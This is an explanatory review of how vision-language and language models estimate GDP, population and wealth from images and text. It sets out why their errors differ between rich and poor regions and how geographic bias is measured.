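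Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's R² on house prices from 0.373 to 0.602 but left Llama 4 Maverick's unchanged.

### UrbanCLIP and UrbanVLP

The two specialised models instead use contrastive learning. They are named after CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model trained to match images with captions.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *UrbanCLIP*, applied the idea to satellite images of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen:

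1. An existing vision-language model writes a description of each satellite image, and the researchers remove false or vague statements.
2. One network turns the image into a list of numbers and another does the same for the description. Training makes the two lists similar when image and description belong together, and different when they don't.
3. The researchers freeze the image network and train a small additional network to turn its output into GDP, population or carbon emissions.

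For an image *I* and its description *T*, in a batch of *m* pairs, half of the contrastive loss in step 2 is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(e^I\cdot e^T)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp(e^I\cdot e^T_i)}$$

where *e* is the list of numbers for an image or a description. The loss is small when the image matches its own description better than the other descriptions in the batch. The other half swaps the roles of image and text. A second loss trains the model to write the description itself.

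*UrbanVLP* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added an encoding of the coordinates and up to 25 street images per region, each with its own generated description.

In CityLens, UrbanVLP clearly outperformed every general model on GDP and house prices. It is a specialised model that uses a long list of learned numbers for each region, while the regression uses 13. It did worse than most of the general models on population, even though it scored 0.714 on population in Beijing in its own paper. UrbanCLIP's R² for population varies even more. It was 0.407 for Beijing in its own paper, 0.655 for Beijing in the UrbanVLP paper and 0.030 across the cities in CityLens. Differences this large between datasets make it risky to compare scores from different papers, even for the same method and city.

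### GDP, city by city

Liu and colleagues used the regression method for the city-by-city GDP results mentioned earlier, which covered 100 regions in each of 13 cities. R² was above 0.43 in San Francisco, Shanghai and São Paulo, but near zero or negative in Mumbai and Moscow.

A bias audit of the same cities, in an appendix, reports an R² of 0.399 for the Global North and 0.168 for the Global South. The normalized error differed less and was only about 10% higher in the South (0.869 against 0.787). If 0.168 is the average of the seven southern cities' scores, and the audit used the same results, the five cities other than Shanghai and São Paulo average 0.06 at most. In that case, R² differs more among the southern cities than between the two groups.

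The researchers suggest two reasons for the failures in Mumbai and Moscow. The first is that rich and poor live close together in some cities, which weakens the link between how a street looks and how much its area produces. By the same reasoning, they credit Shanghai's success partly to its orderly layout. They didn't test this explanation, and other evidence doesn't fit it well. São Paulo is known for favelas next to luxury towers, yet it was among the cities with the best estimates. And when Hao and colleagues compared seven methods in four Chinese cities, GDP was hardest to estimate in Shanghai, where the best R² was 0.334, against 0.446 in Guangzhou and over 0.53 in Beijing and Shenzhen. They used different images and methods, but if Shanghai's layout makes GDP easier to estimate, it should have helped there too.

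The second suggested reason is poor or patchy street images. CityLens partly tests this with a second version that uses images from Mapillary, a platform where anyone can upload street photographs and where quality and coverage are generally lower. The mean R² of the 17 models fell from 0.28 to 0.16 for population but stayed at 0.43 for GDP, so worse images don't necessarily worsen GDP estimates. The test is imperfect because only 805 of the original 1,000 GDP regions had enough Mapillary images, and there are no separate results for Mumbai or Moscow.

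The differences between cities may have more ordinary explanations. A city whose sampled regions have similar GDP gets a low R² even if the errors are small. The modelled GDP grid may also be less accurate in some cities than in others. With only 100 regions, an R² of 0.43 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.15, which is precise enough to separate São Paulo from Mumbai, but not to rank the cities in between.

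### Satellite images against street images

Liu and colleagues compared the two types of image by asking Gemini 2.0 Flash for direct estimates of house prices, public transport use and driving. Street images alone did about as well as both types together, and much better than the satellite image alone. They suggest this is because street images show informative details, such as shop signs and the condition of buildings, and because models were trained on far more street images than satellite images.

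Hao and colleagues had found the opposite. These are R² values for Beijing, where the street-only and satellite-only models are two versions of UrbanCLIP and the combined model is UrbanVLP:

| Indicator | Street only | Satellite only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.188 | 0.514 | 0.537 |
| Population | 0.435 | 0.655 | 0.714 |
| House price | 0.451 | 0.501 | 0.503 |

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because street images may suit some indicators better than others. In Hao and colleagues' results, street images were far behind satellite images on GDP and population, which depend on building density and land use, but only slightly behind on house prices. CityLens compared the image types on house prices and two commuting indicators, not on GDP or population. The satellite images in CityLens are also coarse, and Gemini had no training on the task, while Hao and colleagues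 trained their models on satellite images of the same city.

Neither comparison includes a poor country, and the CityLens commuting data are all American. In poor rural areas, satellite images are often the only ones available. In *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level*, Sarmadi, Hall and colleagues (2025) ranked villages by having ChatGPT compare satellite images two at a time, which avoids relying on an unexplained scale. The ranking was about as accurate as that of a model trained on image features picked out by experts, and more accurate than the experts' own wealth classifications. This is encouraging for ranking villages, but a ranking doesn't give a poverty rate.

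### Where the cameras have not been

Street images are missing from many places, and the places that have them are not a random sample. *CityLens* includes a region in its worldwide data only if the researchers could collect at least ten street images there, so its scores don't cover neighbourhoods that no camera car has visited. Using Mapillary as the image source excluded a fifth of the GDP regions and a third of the house price regions.

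Coverage is incomplete even on photographed streets. According to *AI vs Human Expert Reasoning* (2026), citing Fan and colleagues, Google Street View captures only about 62.4% of building façades and overrepresents non-residential buildings. Images that show mostly shops and offices give a model less evidence of residents' living standards.

Accuracy also depends on the number of images. UrbanVLP's accuracy rose with each increase up to 25 street images per region, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose similarly up to 20. A district with three usable photographs will therefore tend to get a worse estimate than one with twenty, even if the model is unbiased and interprets both places equally well.

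### Photographs from low-income places

However, models do not interpret both places equally well. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, tested CLIP on Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs of household items and activities from homes in 63 countries, with each household's income. For each topic, such as "toilet", they used CLIP to rank all the photographs by how well they matched the caption "This is a photo of a toilet". They then took as many of the top photographs as there were photographs of that topic in the collection and counted how many were correct.

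CLIP missed 86.5% of the photographs in the poorest quarter of the collection, which came from homes living on less than about $195 a month. It found 86.5% of the photographs of toilet paper from the richest quarter and 7.3% of those from the poorest. Seven of the ten countries with the worst results were in Africa.

Part of this gap comes from the labels. In a poor household, the photograph labelled "toilet paper" may show leaves, grass or a newspaper, and a model that doesn't call these toilet paper isn't really making a mistake. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) instead describes objects by their use, such as something that "provides a means to clean oneself". On SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP, this narrowed the gap between high- and low-income households by 11%.

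More training data hasn't closed the gap either. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares SigLIP models trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion examples. With 1 billion, the largest model correctly classified 32.3% of Dollar Street photographs from homes with incomes under $200 a month and 64.5% of those from homes with incomes over $1,998. With 100 billion, it reached 34.1% and 66.1%, so the gap stayed at 32 percentage points. *STAMP* (2026) finds that better model designs improve accuracy for all income groups, but by more percentage points for richer households.

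Income seems to matter more than continent. The smallest SigLIP model, trained on 100 billion examples, had a 29-point gap between the poorest and richest homes in Dollar Street. On GeoDE, a set of object photographs from six world regions, it scored 88.8% for Africa and 93.3% for Europe. GeoDE is a much easier test, which leaves less room for a gap, but the difference between the two gaps is consistent with the city results, where the divide between North and South explained little.

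Models are also worse at locating photographs from poor countries. *GeoBiaset* (2026) reviews several studies of this, including one by Uribe and colleagues in which accuracy dropped sharply on African images and wrong guesses leaned towards richer countries. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports smaller location errors in Europe for every model it covers, although its landmark photographs cover Europe much more thoroughly than other continents.

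A model that mistakes Nairobi for a richer city would probably overestimate its GDP. CityLens prevents this error by naming the city in the prompt when it asks for an estimate. The regression method lacks this safeguard because it relies on the model to recognise what is in each street image. Liu and colleagues describe mistakes by Gemma3-4B, such as missing street signs, reporting people who weren't there and underrating the greenery. They did not measure whether such mistakes are more common in Mumbai than in San Francisco, which would be the most direct test of whether poor image recognition causes the regional errors in GDP estimates.

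## Why errors differ between regions

A model may do worse in Mumbai than in San Francisco because it recognizes images of Mumbai less well, because it learned from less text about the city or fewer surveys there, or because it relies on signs of wealth that don't hold in India. The ground truth may also be wrong. Several of these causes can operate at once, but they don't all push estimates in the same direction, so the direction of the error can sometimes help rule one out.

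### Uneven text

The most common explanation is that the internet has far more text about some places than about others. This is hard to check, because companies rarely publish the text they train their models on. Researchers instead look for indirect evidence in the models.

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a model, and it is low for the kind of writing that was common in training. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, measured it on English tweets from the areas around 927 airports. Each of their 86,186 samples contained one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "money" and "school", to keep the topics comparable. They tested six models from the OPT and BLOOM families, each with at most 3 billion parameters.

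For the largest OPT model, perplexity was 1.17 standard deviations below the worldwide average in the United States, but 1.06 above it in India and 1.38 above it in Malaysia. Perplexity was close to the average in Nigeria (0.22 above) and Tanzania (0.07 above), and lower in both than in France (0.61 above). Dunn and colleagues found no clear relation between a country's perplexity and its GDP per capita or population, or between a city's perplexity and its international air traffic.

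This is evidence against the simple explanation that models learn more about rich countries because those countries produce more text. It is weaker evidence about estimates of wealth or population, because a model can learn how people in Lagos write without learning much about the city's districts.

The OPT and BLOOM families also had much the same strengths and weaknesses, although OPT was trained on English alone and BLOOM on 46 languages. Dunn and colleagues take this to mean that the choice of training data does not change the overall pattern. But both families were trained mainly on online text, so they may share the same gaps in what the internet covers.

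Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, looked for gaps in knowledge about places. They applied four indicators to ten models, from the small, older BERT to Llama 3 and GPT-3.5:

1. The share of cities with over 100,000 people whose names are in the model's vocabulary, its fixed list of words and word fragments. Words that are frequent in the training text get a place on this list.
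2. How often the model names the right country for a capital or large city.
3. How well distances between cities on the map match distances between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their names inside the model.
4. A distortion index for each country's largest cities, (1 + *D*sem) / (1 + *D*geo), where *D*sem is their average distance from other cities in the embeddings and *D*geo is the distance on the map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

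The first indicator differs widely between regions for BERT, whose vocabulary contains the names of 34% of large North American cities and 23% of European ones, but only 5% of African ones. The indicator doesn't work for generative models because their vocabularies consist mostly of word fragments, and the few city names they contain tend to be spelled like ordinary words, such as Bath.

The second indicator does work for most generative models, and there the gap between Africa and Europe largely disappears. These are the percentages of large cities for which three models named the right country:

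| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 19 | 53 | 37 | 21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71 | 81 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81 | 84 | 71 | 75 |

Decoupes and colleagues say language models have the least knowledge of Africa, even though GPT-3.5 did better on African cities than on European ones. The North American scores are hard to interpret because many American cities share names with European cities, such as Paris, Rome or Athens.

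The other two indicators are less informative. In Llama 3, distances between embeddings explained only 8% of the variation in real distances in both Africa and North America. On the distortion index, Oceania's average was 78 to 81% of Europe's in all eight models with published results. This uniformity suggests that the index mostly reflects geography. Oceania is far from most of the world's big cities, which makes *D*geo large whatever a model has learned.

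Weak knowledge of a place does not always make a model worse at tasks about it. Decoupes and colleagues tested how well language models sorted English tweets about 19 natural disasters. The models' second- and third-best scores were for earthquakes in Ecuador and Mexico, and their worst was for Hurricane Dorian in the United States. The type of disaster seemed to matter more than the country.

Other tests support the narrower claim that models do better on places whose names appear often in their training text. In *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), Llama 3 answered about 54% of questions correctly when both places had fairly familiar names, and about 30% when both were among the least familiar. Familiarity explained the results better than whether a place was Western. In *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, three model families scored highest on the capital region, and their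 scores for the other regions fell in a similar order, which suggests a common gap in the available text. The pattern is less regular in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026). Eight of ten models scored highest on Spain, but one model did about equally well on every country.

A larger model doesn't necessarily close the gap between regions. In *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, Stillman and Kruspe gave four models 20 random points in each of 177 countries and asked which country each point was in. Llama 3.1 8B got an average of 13.3 of the 20 points right per European country and 3.3 per African country. Llama 3.3 70B got 4.8 and 1.5. It also tended to name countries with large populations (a correlation of 0.61) and large GDPs (0.54), so it may guess prominent countries when it doesn't know the answer.

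### Missing and outdated labels

Where surveys and censuses are rare, a fine-tuned model has few local examples to learn from, and those may be old. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) compared asset wealth in censuses taken ten years apart in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*. The R² between the earlier and later census was 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique. The negative value means that Mozambique's old census predicted a place's current wealth less accurately than the current national average did. Part of this error may come from a general change in wealth rather than a change in which places were richer or poorer than others.

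New surveys may become rarer. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) thought new DHS data were unlikely after the funding cuts at USAID, the American aid agency that coordinated the surveys.

The best evidence that local labels matter comes from a control experiment in *WILDS* (2020), a set of tests of how well models perform on unfamiliar data. In one test, models that estimated village wealth from satellite images were less accurate in countries absent from their training data. The drop in accuracy was much smaller when the training data included examples from those countries, so most of it came from their absence rather than from those countries being harder to estimate.

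Missing labels can't directly explain errors in zero-shot estimates, so the gap in error rates between rich and poor countries in WorldBench, for example, must have some other cause.

### Uneven images

Vision-language models learn from captioned pictures, few of which come from poor countries. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined three large public collections used to train such models. They took English captions that mention any of 20 common things, such as houses and flags, and used a language model to identify each image's country from place names in the caption. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images, all of Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. The number of images from a country correlated strongly with its total GDP (ρ = 0.82). This correlation partly reflects country size, because larger countries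 tend to have higher total GDP.

Caption language accounts for some of the imbalance. South America's share rose to 26.4% in Spanish captions. The number of images from a country also correlated only moderately with their diversity, so a model could be trained on thousands of photographs of Kenyan houses and still learn little about most Kenyan housing if the houses shown are all similar.

In the Dollar Street test, far more training data left the performance gap between rich and poor homes unchanged. This suggests that a shortage of images isn't the main problem, but it doesn't prove it, because the extra images may have had the same imbalance.

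Satellite images provide a better test because they cover the whole world. Zheng and colleagues trained their model, Tempov, on three million pairs of satellite images of 250,000 settlements worldwide, and then on wealth surveys. In African countries whose surveys they had left out of training, the model still ordered places well by wealth (r² above 0.65), but the overall level of its estimates was less reliable, which a lack of satellite images is unlikely to explain.

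### The same appearance, different wealth

A model can fail in a new region because it has seen nothing similar or because the relation between appearance and wealth is different there, and these two causes are easy to confuse. A model trained on inland villages may misjudge the wealth of a fishing village on stilts because it has never seen anything like it. A model trained on thousands of dense neighbourhoods, nearly all of them rich, may overestimate wealth in a city where neighbourhoods that look the same are poor.

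Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to measure how much each problem contributes. Let *P* be the training regions, *Q* the new regions and *S* the kinds of places that are common in both. *R*<sub>P</sub> and *R*<sub>Q</sub> are the model's average errors on places with a given appearance in the training regions and the new regions. The increase in error is then the sum of three parts:

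$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P]=\big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big)+E_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first part is large if the new regions have more of the kinds of places that were already hard to predict in training. The middle part compares places that look alike, so it captures a change in how their features relate to the quantity being estimated. The last part is large if the model does badly on places that were rare or absent in training.

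A changed relation between the inputs and the outcome needs a different remedy from missing training examples. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Their method for explaining the drop correctly attributed much of it to a changed relation, because the researchers had deliberately left out education, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another experiment, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under reached 66% on the general population. The problem there was missing examples, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%.

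A method that reduces one of these problems can worsen the other. Cai and colleagues also studied a way of training a model to classify land use in satellite images by making its representations of old and new images similar. This reduced the errors from unfamiliar images but increased those from a changed relation between image and land use, and the model was no more accurate on the new images than one trained in the ordinary way.

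Some evidence suggests that models estimating wealth use different cues in different cities. Levy Abitbol and Karsai (2020), in *Socioeconomic correlations of urban patterns inferred from aerial images*, trained a separate model for each of five French cities and traced which parts of the images influenced its income estimates. Residential areas contributed more to high estimates in Lyon, Lille and Marseille, but more to low estimates in Paris and Nice. The true relation between housing density and income does not explain this difference, because it was similar in all five cities, with very dense housing more common in poorer areas.

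*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) provides more direct evidence from ten countries. The satellite-based estimates relied heavily on how built-up an area was, and they were more accurate in countries where towns are much richer than the countryside. In the United States and the Philippines, where living in a town is less closely linked to wealth, the estimates tended to miss the urban poor.

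Wang and colleagues blame a similar shortcut, that "dense infrastructure implies high income", for errors in fine-tuned vision-language models, but they did not test this. The control experiment in WILDS can't distinguish between the two problems either, because local examples would help with both. Failures to transfer can also have causes unrelated to appearance. Tan and colleagues describe a study of 11 development indicators in four countries which found that the satellite method did not transfer readily, partly because its accuracy depended on technical settings.

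### Shrinkage towards the average

Even with balanced data, a model that is uncertain will tend to give estimates that are too close to the average. Suppose its estimates follow this rule on a scale from 0 to 10:

estimate = 5 + 0.6 × (true value − 5)

Suppose every estimate lies 40% of the way from the true value to the average true value, which is 5. A place with a true value of 1 gets an estimate of 2.6, and a place with a true value of 9 gets 7.4. The poorest places look richer than they are and the richest look poorer. The order of places does not change, so the rank correlation (ρ) is still 1. R² is 0.84, which most researchers in this field would be happy with.

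Shrinkage occurs because models are trained to make their errors as small as possible overall. Pettersson and colleagues give the example of a satellite image that suggests a wealth score of 80 out of 100. If the model has seen only one such place in training but thousands with a score around 70, a guess closer to 70 is safer.

The researchers measured the effect with satellite images and wealth data for about 69,000 survey clusters in 30 African countries. The slope averaged 0.79, compared with 0.6 in the example above, so if two villages differed by 10 points, their estimates differed by about 7.9. The models still had a good R² of 0.74 to 0.76. When they trained the same type of network with an added penalty for consistent errors within any fifth of the wealth distribution, the slope rose to 0.99 and R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. Since the images and surveys were the same, the training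 objective must have caused most of the shrinkage.

Estimates shrink towards the average of the training data. If the training regions in the example averaged 7 instead of 5, a place with a true value of 1 would get an estimate of 3.4 instead of 2.6. A model trained mostly on rich regions will therefore overestimate poor ones even more. Zero-shot models can also shrink their estimates, as the population estimates for Cook County showed, but it is harder to know which average they shrink towards.

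### Errors in the ground truth

Some of the measured error may come from the survey data rather than the model, which can make a model seem more accurate in one region than another. If random mistakes make up 10% of the variation in one country's survey data and 30% in another's, a perfect model would have an R² of 0.9 in the first country and 0.7 in the second.

Tempov's R² was higher in the countries with better ground truth. It was about 0.86 in Malawi and 0.74 in Mozambique, where the ground truth came from censuses with precise locations. It averaged 0.66 in Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh, where the ground truth came from the sparser DHS surveys. The countries and the amount of training data also differed, so better ground truth is only one possible reason for the higher R².

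Outdated ground truth skews measured errors in one direction. If a district has grown richer since the last census, a correct estimate of its wealth from a recent image will look too high.

Random error can also distort rankings in a consistent direction, because the poorest place in a country can only move up. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* tests for this by adding random noise as large as the satellite model's errors to the true wealth values. With the noise alone, rural areas ranked too high in most countries, often by more than they did in the satellite estimates. But in the United States and the Philippines, the satellite estimates ranked rural areas too low, which random noise can't explain.

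### GPT-4o's map of GDP

The causes therefore predict different errors in the poorest regions:

| Cause | Expected error in the poorest regions |
|---|---|
| Uneven text or images | Larger, in no fixed direction |
| Missing labels | Larger, and too high if the training regions are richer |
| Changed relation | Too high or too low, depending on the cue |
| Shrinkage towards one average | Too high |
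| Random error in the ground truth | Lower scores, but no fixed direction in the estimates |
| Outdated ground truth | Seemingly too high if the region has grown richer |

Wang and colleagues' map of GPT-4o's GDP estimates shows Africa too low and Europe too high, the opposite of what shrinkage predicts. But this map, like those of Manvi and colleagues (2024), shows only ranks, so it doesn't rule out shrinkage as the cause.

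Shrinkage towards a single average doesn't change ranks, so it couldn't cause this pattern and wouldn't be visible on the map, though it could still be present. For example, GPT-4o might rate an African region 3.4 when its true rating is 3, and an Asian region 3.6 when its true rating is 2. Both estimates would be too high, but the African region would rank too low. The map therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4o's actual estimates for Africa are too low.

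Shrinkage towards a separate average for each continent could produce the pattern. If the averages are 3 for Africa and 7 for Europe, and the slope is again 0.6, an African region with a true value of 6 gets 4.8, while a European region with a true value of 5 gets 5.8, so the richer region ends up below the poorer one. But an African region with a true value of 1 would get 1.8, which is too high. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether GPT-4o also underestimates the poorest parts of Africa.

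If the map is representative, it shows that GPT-4o's errors depend on the continent as well as on how rich a place is. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training data from developed economies. They think this data made the estimates too uniform and led the model to underestimate less-represented regions. These two effects are hard to reconcile, because estimates that are too uniform would normally be too high for poor regions.

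Unfamiliar text is another plausible explanation for GPT-4o's errors, since the text-only models that Manvi and colleagues (2024) tested also ranked Africa too low, though for population density. A misleading visual cue could also be responsible, because GPT-4o received a satellite image as well as an address. Removing the image and then the address would help to distinguish between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues ran that test on their own model and not on GPT-4o.

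## Measures of geographic bias

Most studies pool all their test places and report a single ρ or R². A pooled score can be high even if every estimate for one region is too low, or if the model can't tell richer districts from poorer ones within any region. Other measures detect these errors, but each misses something too.

### What pooled scores hide

Suppose region A has three districts with true values of 9, 8 and 7, and region B has three with true values of 4, 3 and 2. One model estimates all three values in A correctly but gives 2, 1 and 0 for B, each too low by 2. Another model estimates 7, 8 and 9 for A and 2, 3 and 4 for B. Its average is right in both regions, but its estimates reverse the order of the districts within each region.

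| Measure | Model that underestimates B | Model that reverses the order |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ρ | 1 | 0.54 |
| Pooled R² | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Average error in A and in B | 0 and −2 | 0 and 0 |
| ρ within A and within B | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 |
| R² within A and within B | 1 and −5 | −3 and −3 |

The underestimate doesn't change pooled ρ, because the districts in B were already the bottom three. The pooled squared Pearson correlation, the measure that *GeoLLM* and the satellite studies report, is 0.99. Pooled R² falls to 0.71, which would still count as a good result in this field. The squared errors add up to 12, while the total variation among the six true values is 41.5, of which 37.5 comes from the difference between the two regions. The variation within B is only 2, so the same errors give an R² of 1 − 12/2 = −5 for B alone.

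The model that reverses the order of districts has respectable pooled scores because its estimates still distinguish a rich region from a poor one. An agency that used it to decide which districts of region B to help first would start with the richest.

These effects grow with the difference between the regions' true values. If the true values and estimates in A were all 10 higher, the model that underestimates B would have a pooled R² of 0.96 with the same errors. A good pooled score is therefore easy to get on a worldwide test, because countries differ so much.

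Pooling also gives the most weight to the places with the most data. North America makes up 78% of the *ListQA* dataset, so a model that gained one point there and lost three points everywhere else would still improve its overall score.

A simple baseline can show how much of a pooled score comes from one broad difference, such as that between urban and rural areas. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* compares its wealth estimates with a satellite-based prediction of whether each place is urban, and reports separate scores for urban and rural areas. If the urban prediction ranks places by wealth nearly as well as the wealth estimates do, those estimates add little beyond distinguishing urban from rural areas.

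### Signed errors and rank-error maps

The most direct measure of directional error is the average signed error in each region, where overestimates count as positive and underestimates as negative. It is one of two parts of the mean squared error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2=\bar{e}^2+\operatorname{Var}(e)$$

Here *e* is the estimate minus the true value and *ē* is its average over the region. In region B, the model that underestimates has a mean squared error of 4, all of it from the average error. The model that reverses the order has a mean squared error of 2.67, all of it from the variance of its errors. Adding 2 to every estimate for B would correct the first model but make the second model's estimates 2 too high on average.

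A model's average error in a region can be zero even if it overestimates poor districts and underestimates rich ones, because the errors cancel out. The slope of the estimates against the true values measures this pattern, called shrinkage.

Signed errors also require estimates on a known scale, which zero-shot ratings lack. Manvi and colleagues (2024) therefore used signed rank errors. They ranked the 2,000 locations by rating and by true value, rescaled both sets of ranks from 0 to 1, and coloured each location red if its rating ranked it too high and blue if too low. An error of −0.1 means a location is ranked about 200 places too low.

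Such a map shows which parts of the world a model ranks too high or too low relative to the rest. It misses any error that leaves the order intact, so a map for the model that underestimates B would be blank. It can also exaggerate small errors, because where many locations have almost the same true value, a tiny error can move one of them hundreds of places. Manvi and colleagues averaged the maps over their five models, which brings out the errors that the models share but hides those of any single model. Averaging the rank errors over each continent would have produced numbers that later studies could compare.

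### Scores for each region

Calculating the error and R² separately for each region shows accuracy gaps directly. The two measures can give conflicting results, as they did for the Global North and South in CityLens. R² can be low where the true values are similar, even if the errors are small. The error doesn't have this problem, but it tends to be larger where the true values are larger or more varied. Studies need to report both measures, along with the number of places used to calculate each score.

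Neither R² nor the size of the error shows whether estimates are too high or too low. A correlation within each region does not detect a uniform error. For example, the model that underestimates region B still has a ρ and a Pearson's r of 1 there.

The result also depends on how researchers draw the regions. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives an example with 52 people on a map, where a model gives a negative decision to 54% of them overall but to 90% in one small area. If grid lines cut through that area, each of the resulting cells can have an unremarkable share. *B-Fair* (2026) cites work in which changing the divisions of the map could make a model look fair or biased without reducing its accuracy. Researchers who choose the boundaries after seeing the errors can therefore influence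 the result.

### Regional gaps and worst-region scores

A regional gap compares the best region with the worst, either as a difference or as a ratio. Moayeri and colleagues describe error rates as 1.5 times higher in Sub-Saharan Africa than in North America, a difference of 0.145. If a new model halved every error, the difference would halve but the ratio would stay at 1.5, so researchers could disagree about whether the gap had shrunk.

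The gap between regions can also shrink because estimates get worse in the best region. If R² falls from 0.7 to 0.35 in the best region and stays at 0.3 in the worst, the gap nearly disappears even though estimates have improved in neither. A model that ranks places in reverse order in both regions has no gap, because it is equally bad in both.

The worst-region score avoids this problem, since it improves only if performance in the worst region does. Land-use classification is a common task for measuring it. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) scores models by their accuracy in the worst of five world regions. That region was usually Africa, although Oceania had fewer training images, so the amount of training data alone would not have identified it.

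A worst-group score depends on which groups a study compares. For village wealth, *WILDS* reports the average Pearson correlation and the lower of the urban and rural correlations. The lower correlation tests whether a model does more than distinguish urban from rural areas, but it doesn't identify the country where the model performs worst. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) reports average and worst-group scores for four image datasets, with continents as the groups in one, urban and rural areas in another and ecological zones in a third. Worst-group scores from different datasets may therefore not be comparable.

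Both measures are sensitive to chance because they depend on extreme values. Suppose a model is equally accurate in 13 cities, but each city's measured R² has a margin of error of ±0.15, roughly the margin in CityLens. The measured R² of the best and worst cities would still differ by about 0.25 on average. Showing that a new method had reduced a gap from 0.3 to 0.2 would therefore require much more data.

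### The bias score for ratings of people

None of these measures works for topics without a ground truth, such as the morality of a place's residents. For these, Manvi and colleagues (2024) proposed a bias score:

$$B=\rho(x,y)\cdot\operatorname{MAD}(x)\cdot a^2$$

- ρ(*x*, *y*) is the Spearman correlation between the ratings *x* and an "anchor" *y*, such as the infant survival rate, which stands in for living standards.
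- MAD(*x*) is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the ratings from their own mean. It can be at most 4.95 on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9.
- *a* is the share of questions that the model answers.

Each factor corresponds to one acceptable way for a model to behave. ρ is close to zero if the model's ratings are random, MAD is zero if it rates every place the same, and the answer rate, *a*, is zero if it refuses every question. The researchers squared the answer rate to reward refusals further, so a model that refuses half the questions gets a quarter of the score it would otherwise get.

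The five models of 2024 had average bias scores from 0.09 (Llama 2 70B) to 0.54 (Gemini Pro). These scores are hard to interpret because each is a product of several factors. For example, Mixtral 8x7B's ratings of intelligence correlated more strongly with infant survival than its ratings of likability did (0.65 versus 0.47), but had a lower bias score (0.19 versus 0.43). The intelligence ratings must have had a narrower spread or more refusals, but readers can't tell which from the score alone.

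A model's bias score can also fall because the model answers less often, even if its ratings follow the same pattern. Wongso and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna to rate residents' intelligence at 500 locations from coordinates, then repeated the test with the scale reversed. The correlation with infant mortality barely changed (−0.48 and −0.49), but the answer rate fell from 90% to 39%. Under the score's formula, this drop in answers reduces the bias score by about three quarters. They advise reading the score together with the correlation.

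The reward for refusing makes sense when a model is asked to rate people's morality, where refusing is a good answer. It makes less sense for population estimates, because refusing to estimate the population of a poor district while answering for a rich one would itself be a form of geographic bias.

The score is also unsuitable for GDP or wealth, because accurate estimates *should* correlate with living standards. A version for factual indicators could correlate the signed errors with the anchor instead. For the model that underestimates region B, the errors correlate with the true values (ρ = 0.88), so poorer places tend to get lower estimates relative to the truth. In real data, the anchor should come from a different source than the ground truth. Otherwise, random mistakes in the ground truth, which appear in the errors with the opposite sign, would create a correlation even for a perfect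 model.

### Spatial self-information

All the regional scores require someone to draw the regions first. Clustering scores look instead for places where errors bunch together. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *TorchSpatial*, built theirs on Moran's I, a standard measure of whether neighbouring places have similar values:

$$I=\frac{N}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

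*N* is the number of places, and *w* is 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs. If high values lie next to high values and low next to low, the products are positive and *I* approaches 1. On a chessboard, where neighbouring squares always have opposite colours, *I* is −1. A random arrangement gives a value close to 0.

The same value of *I* can be common by chance in one set of places and very rare in another. Wang, Janowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Information Theoretical Roots of Spatial Dependence Measures*, therefore converted it into spatial self-information:

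$$J=-\log P(I)$$

*P*(*I*) is the probability of getting this *I* if the same values were arranged at random. Under random arrangement, *I* roughly follows a normal distribution, whose mean and variance can be calculated directly without thousands of random trials. *J* is higher when the pattern is less likely. With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a thousand gives a *J* of 6.9.

*TorchSpatial* applies this to a model's errors as follows:

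1. Label each test result as good or bad. For a classification, bad means the wrong class. For a number, it can mean an unusually large error.
2. For each bad result, find its nearest neighbours within a set radius. Wu and colleagues recommend about 100 neighbours, and used a radius of 100 km for image classification and 1,000 km for population density and other numbers.
3. Fill the circle with evenly spaced background points and give them a value of 0.
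4. Give every test place a value of 1 and calculate *J*. This is the "unmarked" score, and it depends only on where the test places are.
5. Give good results a value of 1 and bad results −1, and calculate *J* again. This is the "marked" score, which also depends on where the errors are.
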